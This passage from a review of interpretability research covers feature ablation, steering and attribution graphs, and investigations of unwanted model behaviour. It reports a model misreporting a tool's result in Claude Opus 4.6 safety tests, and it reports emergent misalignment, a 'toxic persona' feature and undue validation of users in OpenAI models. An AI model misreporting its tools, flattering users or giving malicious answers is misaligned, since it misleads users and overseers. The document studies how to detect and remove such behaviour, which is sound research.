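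The same cluster, "not[southern capitals]", is harder to interpret on a question whose answer is Atlanta. Llama prefers "Georgia" there, and ablating clusters that seem irrelevant leaves the probability of "Atlanta" at about 34%. Ablating "not[southern capitals]" lowers it to 26.6%, although the label suggests that it should rise. The cluster may suppress "Georgia" even more than "Atlanta", in which case removing it could raise both logits and still make "Atlanta" less likely. Comparing the logits with and without the ablation would show whether the label is wrong.

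Clusters with similar labels can also differ in importance. Ablating "Georgia Savannah" reduces Atlanta to 5.5%, but ablating "Los Angeles California" reduces Sacramento only from about 94% to 89%. A test on one state is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles the others.

### Swapping 49 states for Texas

Birardi and Paulo used the human-annotated Dallas graph to compare automatic clusters with human ones. They started from each of the other 49 states and tried to make Gemma answer "Austin". The suppressed features always came from the automatic clusters, and only the amplified ones varied:

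| Features amplified | States with a successful swap | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic clusters | 40 of 49 | 97 |
| Human clusters | 38 of 49 | 4 |
| 10 most influential | 3 of 49 | 10 |
| 21 most influential | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| 100 most influential | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| 200 most influential | 1 of 49 | 200 |
| Human clusters with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3 |

(Birardi and Paulo's main text calls the last row a random control, but their appendix describes it as the human annotators' features with the labels shuffled.)

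A difference of two states is too small to show that the automatic clusters are better. The human clusters also used far fewer features, about four per swap compared with 97 for the automatic ones. Influence alone doesn't explain the success of either set, because the 100 most influential features had over twice the total influence of the automatic clusters but worked for only six states.

The comparison slightly favours the automatic and human clusters, though, because they had more chances to succeed. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of these clusters: the city, the state or the capital alone, each pair, and all three. A state counted as a success if any combination worked. The most influential features had no labels to divide them by, so there was only one combination to try.

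An earlier version of the experiment gave those features the automatic labels and tried all seven combinations. The top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% in the newer version. Birardi and Paulo consider the newer version fairer because a control for labels shouldn't use the labels, but it also makes only one attempt instead of seven.

The control with shuffled labels helps to separate these explanations, because it used all seven combinations and never succeeded. Extra attempts alone were therefore not enough, at least for those features, which had less than a third of the influence of the correctly labelled human ones. A better control would divide the 100 most influential features at random and try seven combinations of the parts. The earlier version still suggests that labels help to decide which of the influential features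 to amplify.

### Searching for the best amplification

The standard strength of 20 is often too high. In a swap from Indiana to Arkansas, Gemma produced a meaningless token at 20 but correctly answered "Little Rock" at 5. So when a swap failed, Birardi and Paulo tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 20 and stopped at the first success. If none worked, they found the interval where the model's output changed fastest and tried six more strengths there. Most successes with labelled clusters were at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes.

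A search like this makes a chance success more likely. If a random intervention had an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed 51% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the increase should be smaller, but the controls still need to go through the same search.

The next table shows that the success rates for labelled clusters rise with each choice. The second column uses the combination that works best for the subject as a whole, and the third allows a different combination for each pair.

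| Subject | All clusters, strength 20 | One combination for all pairs | Best combination for each pair | After searching strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 31.4% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Authors | 6.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Founders | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Painters | 4.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

Choosing the combination matters far more than choosing the strength. The 72.8% for capitals counts every pair for which at least one of the tested settings worked. A single combination chosen in advance and used at the standard strength should work for about 44% of pairs.

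The best combination usually leaves out the clusters for the entity in the prompt. For authors, amplifying the book and author clusters succeeded for 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character clusters reduced this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the character features represent the model's input, while the others represent the output it should produce.

The controls had the same search over strengths:

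| Subject | Labelled clusters | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The search had the largest effect on the random features for founders, raising their success rate from 1.5% to 7.6%. Without it, the labelled clusters would have appeared to succeed 28 times as often as random features, instead of about five times.

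The 0.7% for capitals is probably too low. Single random sets succeeded 4.6% of the time before any search, and taking the best of three sets can't reduce the success rate. Before any gain from the search, the best-of-three rate would be between 4.6% and 13.8%, depending on how the successes were spread over the pairs, which is still far below 72.8%.

The result for painters is much less certain. The test with the most influential features covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. The labelled clusters alone succeeded on eight of these and the influential features alone on three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

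### What wrong answers can show

A failed swap can help correct a label. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Windows with Oculus, Gemma favoured "Rift", the name of Oculus's product, instead of naming the company's founder. The features in the "company" clusters therefore seem to represent products. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The features moved the answer to the right state but apparently weren't specific to Topeka.

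Explanations for an intervention's effect are easy to invent after seeing the output. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for numbers ending in 6 while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The model seems to have used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Fixing the features' labels and groups before the test, as Lindsey and colleagues did, makes a correct prediction more convincing.

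### The margin problem

An attribution graph also predicts how ablating one feature will affect others. The prediction is the change in the ablated feature's activation multiplied by the weights of its outgoing connections. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that these predictions are often poor for TopK SAEs, because removing one feature changes which features are active in the next SAE.

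A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores active. A feature's margin is how far its score must move before it enters or leaves the selection. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and that an ablation in the previous layer slightly changes two of these scores:

| Feature | Score before | Activation before | Score after | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0 |
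| C | 3.0 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

No score changed by more than 0.3, but two activations changed by 3.1. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts a small fall in B and no change in C.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. The SAEs keep 16 or 32 of their 32,768 features at each token. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

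Li's margin graph predicts the new score of every feature, including inactive ones, then selects the top $k$ again. To compare the two graphs, Li divided the size of each prediction's error by that of the true change. This relative error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. For the main pair of SAEs, in Pythia-70M, re-selecting reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121.

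The problem depends on the size of the change and the type of SAE. When Li reduced a feature's activation by only 10%, the ordinary graph's error was 0.017. The error was also low, at 0.075, when Li completely ablated features with a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose activations fall smoothly to zero instead of jumping. JumpReLU features have a cutoff, so their activations can also jump, but Li didn't test any.

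Re-selecting also helps less when an analyst removes many features together, as in a cluster ablation. When all 16 active features were removed from the main pair's first SAE, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary graph's 0.631.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li then tested whether more accurate activations also gave better predictions of the model's output. The task was verb agreement, and the metric was the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. Li put each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M at the next layer, let the model continue from there, and compared the change in the metric with the true effect of the ablation. These are the average errors over 4,893 interventions:

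| Prediction | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attribution graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, because the error term changes too. In a one-dimensional example, suppose an ablation changes the model's real activation by 1. Features entering and leaving the selection change the SAE's reconstruction by 1.5, and the error term changes by −0.5 to make up the difference. Li's test used the new feature activations but kept the old error term, so it would change the activation by 1.5 instead of 1.

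In the real measurements, the entering and leaving features also produced too large a change, at the median 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own. The ordinary graph leaves out most of this change, which makes its feature predictions worse but its output predictions better.

This evidence comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, but it affects how analysts should read the connections in a graph. A connection estimates how much one feature contributes to another's score while the selection of active features stays the same. It doesn't reliably predict which features will be active after an ablation. If a new feature becomes active, the model may not have started a new computation, because a tiny change in score may have pushed the feature past the cutoff. Analysts can check by measuring how much the model's own activation and output changed.

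Predictions over several steps need even more caution. When Li converted the ordinary graph's predictions back into an activation and passed the result through a second block, the error at the third SAE was 0.884, close to the error from predicting no change. Calculating the effect in the residual stream, without the middle SAE, reduced the error to 0.053.

Rerunning the model is also faster than using the margin graph for a small number of interventions. For 48 ablations at one token, rerunning the relevant block took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Li therefore recommends exact recomputation for anyone who only needs to know how the activations change.

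## Three investigations of unwanted behaviour

State capitals and verb forms are convenient tests for these methods because researchers know roughly what they should find. It is harder to start from a complaint about a model's behaviour, find the features responsible and change the behaviour. Researchers have tried this with a classifier that guessed professions from gender, two kinds of bad answer from OpenAI's models, and dangerous medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A shorter investigation, from early 2026, concerns a Claude model that misreported what its tools had returned.

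### A classifier that had learned gender

Marks and colleagues wanted to remove an unwanted signal from a classifier without labelled examples that separate it from the intended signal. They trained the classifier on biographies from Bias in Bios, a public dataset, using only those of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so the labels don't indicate whether the classifier should learn gender or profession.

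The classifier takes Pythia-70M's residual stream near the end of the model, averages it over the tokens of a biography, and applies one linear formula to the result. Training changes only the formula. The researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right for 61.9% of them. When the researchers scored the same outputs as guesses about gender, 87.4% were right. Because the four groups were equal in size, these figures imply that the classifier identified the profession of about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

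Their remedy, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. **Trace a circuit.** The metric was $-\log P$ of the correct label, and ablation set features to zero. With a node threshold of 0.1, the circuit had 67 features.
2. **Read every feature.** Using dashboards, the researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession.
3. **Remove the irrelevant features** by setting them to zero whenever the classifier runs.
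4. **Retrain the linear formula**, if necessary, on the same biased data.

Many of the features simply detected gendered pronouns or names. The features the researchers kept included one for nursing words such as "RN" and another for passages about science and academia.

In the results below, the ideal gender accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The last column gives the profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

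| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

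SHIFT raised the classifier's accuracy on female professors and male nurses from about a quarter to about 85%, and retraining raised it to 91%. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99% to about 92%, then recovered to 95% after retraining. Retraining on biased data could help because the classifier no longer had access to most of the gender features.

The two rows with 55 ablated units are meant as upper limits. The researchers chose those units by their effect on gender accuracy, using balanced data that SHIFT doesn't need. SHIFT's average accuracy matched that of the features chosen this way, which suggests that the human judgements were good. But its lead in worst-group accuracy, the last column, may not be real. If the groups are equal in size, the chosen features' worst-group accuracy can't be 62.9% when their profession accuracy is 88.5% and their gender accuracy is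 54.3%, because another group would need an accuracy above 100%.

Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. As in their other experiments, most of these neurons did not come from before the MLP's output projection.

The keyword classifier is a stronger baseline. It describes each biography by its similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and learns to predict the profession from those 20 numbers. It doesn't require an SAE or anyone to read features, yet it classified about 73% of the female professors and male nurses correctly. An even simpler approach would be to delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training, but the comparison doesn't include this.

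The set-up is artificial in ways that both help and hinder SHIFT. A perfect correlation between gender and profession is harder to deal with than most real biases. But there were only two professions, the model was tiny, and words about gender are easy to recognise. The researchers had also created the bias themselves, so they knew what to expect when they read the features. It would be harder to judge a feature for words like "caring", which could reflect either a nurse's job or a stereotype about women.

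### Bad advice and undue agreement at OpenAI

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause by model diffing, which compares a model's internal features before and after training.

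The researchers ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts and ranked the 2.1 million features of an SAE by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the text too incoherent. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Suppressing it also reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.

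But the features that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. Of the ten features with the strongest effect on it, only four were among the top 100 by change in activation, and one ranked 573rd. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a partial replication in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, after training on bad medical advice. Setting ten selected features to zero in one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. In Llama, however, the same features also became more active after training on good advice, though less so. Some of the increase may therefore come from training on medical advice of any quality.

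Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the ranking by change in activation with a ranking by attribution, which needs only one model. The score is the difference in attribution between two completions of the same prompt, $C$ with the bad behaviour and $C'$ without it. They computed the scores at the tokens of the prompt, where the activations are the same for both completions because the model hasn't started writing either. Only the gradients differ, so the difference for feature $i$ at one token simplifies to

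$$\Delta_i = -\big((g_C - g_{C'})\cdot v_i\big)\,\big((x-\bar x)\cdot v_i\big)$$

where $g_C$ and $g_{C'}$ are the gradients of the loss on each completion. They averaged this over tokens and pairs.

Suppose two features are both 3 above their average activation (the numbers here are invented). The first represents the topic, and its gradient is −0.02 for both completions, so its score is zero however active it is. The second has a gradient of −0.02 for the bad completion and 0.01 for the good one. These differ by 0.03, so its score is 0.03 × 3 = 0.09. The method therefore favours features that predispose the model towards one answer before it starts to write. It would miss a feature that first becomes active halfway through a bad answer.

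The researchers tried this on two models. The first had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and they had 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions for it. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and for this one they had 148 pairs. For each model, they tested the 100 highest-scoring features by suppressing each one in the misaligned model and amplifying it in a separate model that didn't have the problem.

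In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation did, and their average effect was larger. The charts also show the typical range for random features as a control.

This is good evidence that attribution gives a better shortlist, but the two rankings use different information. The attribution ranking depends on completions already sorted into good and bad, while the other only compares two models on the same prompts. A useful third ranking would compare each feature's average activation during the bad completions with its average during the good ones. It would use the same sorted completions without any gradients, so it would show how much the gradients add.

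### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the highest attribution score in both cases. Of all the shortlisted features, it also steered the other model most strongly towards each behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. Attribution had ranked the feature first before the researchers steered anything, so they weren't just picking the best result from many experiments. If the ranking were unrelated to steering strength, the chance of the top-ranked feature also being the strongest in one case would be at most 1 in 100.

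The feature's label depends on which evidence an analyst reads. GPT-5 described the passages that activate it most as long political arguments and emotional public commentary. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the feature "provocative". An analyst who saw only the top passages might have labelled it "politics" and rejected it as irrelevant to a model that agrees with its users too readily.

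It isn't clear why one feature should affect both behaviours. Perhaps extravagant agreement and extravagant malice have a similar tone. Or steering may produce extreme text that a grader marks as bad in either case, even if it doesn't resemble the original bad answers. The 53% and 40% come from amplifying the feature in a model without the problem, so they show what the feature can do. The suppression tests address whether the misaligned models relied on it. In those tests, many of the top features reduced the bad behaviour when suppressed.

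A full explanation also has to include features that the training weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature that fell most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Change in activation was the weaker method in the earlier comparison, but when researchers looked at decreases, the feature it ranked first was a highly effective remedy.

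Suppressing such features in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. They seem to protect against misalignment, while features like the toxic persona produce it. An investigator who looks only for features that became more active would miss the protective ones.

### Harmful medical advice from Llama

The third investigation began with a prompt that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had found by automatic search. In it, a hurried user complains about earlier advice and asks which of several leftover pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes answers without telling the user to check what the pills are. Transluce had also written roughly 150 variants with similar meanings, and the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending on the wording.

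In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for every variant and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They traced back from the last token before the answer, so the attribution scores concern how the model begins its reply, which may or may not determine whether the advice is harmful. They used two further kinds of evidence to connect the clusters to harm:

- **Correlation.** Across the variants, they compared each cluster's attribution score with the rate of harmful answers that Transluce had reported.
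- **Steering.** On the original prompt, they set a cluster's neurons to zero or doubled them at every token, sampled 50 answers, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each was harmful.

Without steering, 28% of answers were harmful. (Transluce had reported 5.5% for the same prompt, but with a different judge.) These are seven of the 20 clusters:

| Cluster label | Correlation with harm | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
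|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | +0.56 | 28% | 66% |
| advice safety refusal | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |
| medical safety disclaimers | −0.71 | 44% | 36% |

All the evidence agrees for the first two clusters. The first has 13 neurons, which respond to the word "pills" and seem to make the model more cautious. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint and has the opposite effect. Steering made some answers incoherent, but not enough to explain the results. Removing the first cluster made 21% of answers incoherent, so even if the judge had counted all of those as harmful, at least 67% of all answers would have been both coherent and harmful.

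The cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" is much harder to explain. Removing it left none of the 50 answers harmful, even though its label and its negative correlation both suggest that it prevents harmful answers. When it was doubled, 38% of answers were harmful, which is within sampling error of the unsteered rate.

One possible explanation is that the label describes how the cluster affects the opening words of a reply, and the same opening can lead to either a warning or bad advice. Another is that the model needs this cluster to engage with the question at all. Arora and colleagues suggest something similar for "urgent medication reminders", which they think is responsible for following instructions in general. (They call that cluster "medical pronouns" elsewhere in the paper, so its label isn't stable either.) Removing either cluster also reduced incoherent answers to 0%.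 A model that gave the same short, evasive reply every time would get the same scores. Reading the 50 answers and testing the model on harmless questions with the cluster removed would show whether it had become safer or just less responsive.

The correlations are also a poor guide to the effects of steering. If a cluster's attribution rises with harm, doubling the cluster should produce more harmful answers than removing it, and the reverse should hold for a negative correlation. This prediction held for only 11 of the 20 clusters, about what one would expect from guessing. It held for five of the eight clusters where the results of doubling and removing differed by more than 20 percentage points. The cluster with the strongest correlation, "advice safety refusal", gave nearly the same result whether the researchers removed or doubled it.

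This can happen because the differences in wording between variants affect many clusters at once. A cluster may respond to a phrase that makes harmful answers less common, even if another part of the model is what prevents them.

Steering itself may also have a general effect. Of the 40 settings (20 clusters, each removed or doubled), 30 produced harmful answers more often than the unsteered model, and the average rate across settings was 39%. Either the rate in the unsteered sample of 50 was low by chance, or disturbing neurons tends to make the model less cautious whatever those neurons do. Steering random sets of neurons would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment didn't include this control. Results of 88%, 90% and 0% are too far from the rest to dismiss, but a change from 28% to 44%, as for "medical safety disclaimers", is weak evidence that the cluster matters.

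### A misreported tool result in Claude Opus 4.6

AI companies have begun to use attribution when they assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes how the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned during safety tests if the result was surprising. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

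The investigators first looked at the active SAE features and found some related to software bugs and deception, so they asked whether the model was misleading the user on purpose. They then traced an attribution graph for the token where the model gave the number and found two competing influences. One came through attention to the tool's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. The stronger one came from the user's original question, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active because the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question.

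Anthropic concluded that the model had probably repeated its own earlier calculation without intending to deceive. Deception features did become active, but on the tokens after the wrong report. A second tool, which uses a language model trained to describe activations in words, also associated those later tokens with deception. So the model may have represented its statement as misleading after making it.

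The features active in the transcript, taken alone, suggested deceit, but the graph suggested a more ordinary explanation. The evidence is limited because the system card gives a simplified graph of one episode and doesn't describe an experiment that suppressed either influence. If the explanation is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature at the user's question should make the model report 492.

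### Whether simpler methods would have worked

In each of these investigations, people already knew about the behaviour and could recognise it in the model's output. Wang and colleagues say this made their task relatively straightforward. They had prompts that reliably produced the behaviour, a language model could grade it, and the training that caused it was brief and narrow. Finding a problem that nobody has noticed would be much harder.

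If the aim is only to repair the model, ordinary training can be enough. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misalignment fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Neither repair required anyone to identify a feature. Ordinary training also worked for the biography classifier, where balanced data gave 93.0% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. SHIFT is useful when balanced data doesn't exist.

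Features had a clearer advantage as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed incorrect examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active with only 5% incorrect data. Their tests of the model's answers first showed signs of misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But they had already linked this feature to the problem, so they also checked whether they could have found it without knowing about the misalignment. They ranked features using only the training data, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were in the top 100, where a careful reader might have noticed them.

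For the medical prompt, deleting the user's complaint and sampling new answers would be a simpler way than tracing neurons to test whether the word "ridiculous" makes harmful advice more likely. Tracing adds a way to change the model's response without changing the prompt. A behavioural test could also check the explanation for Claude's misreported number. If Claude repeats answers it has worked out in advance, it should report the tool's result accurately when the problem is too hard to solve while reading the question.

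Internal evidence is sometimes most useful for showing investigators where to look. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. In one example, the user mentioned drinking vodka and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using a method that translates activations directly into text, without a list of features to label. The resulting descriptions suggested that the model already represented the user as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which supported this explanation.

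The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its response could have found the same fault, but only if someone had thought to check for it. The descriptions can also contain made-up details about the text, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means.
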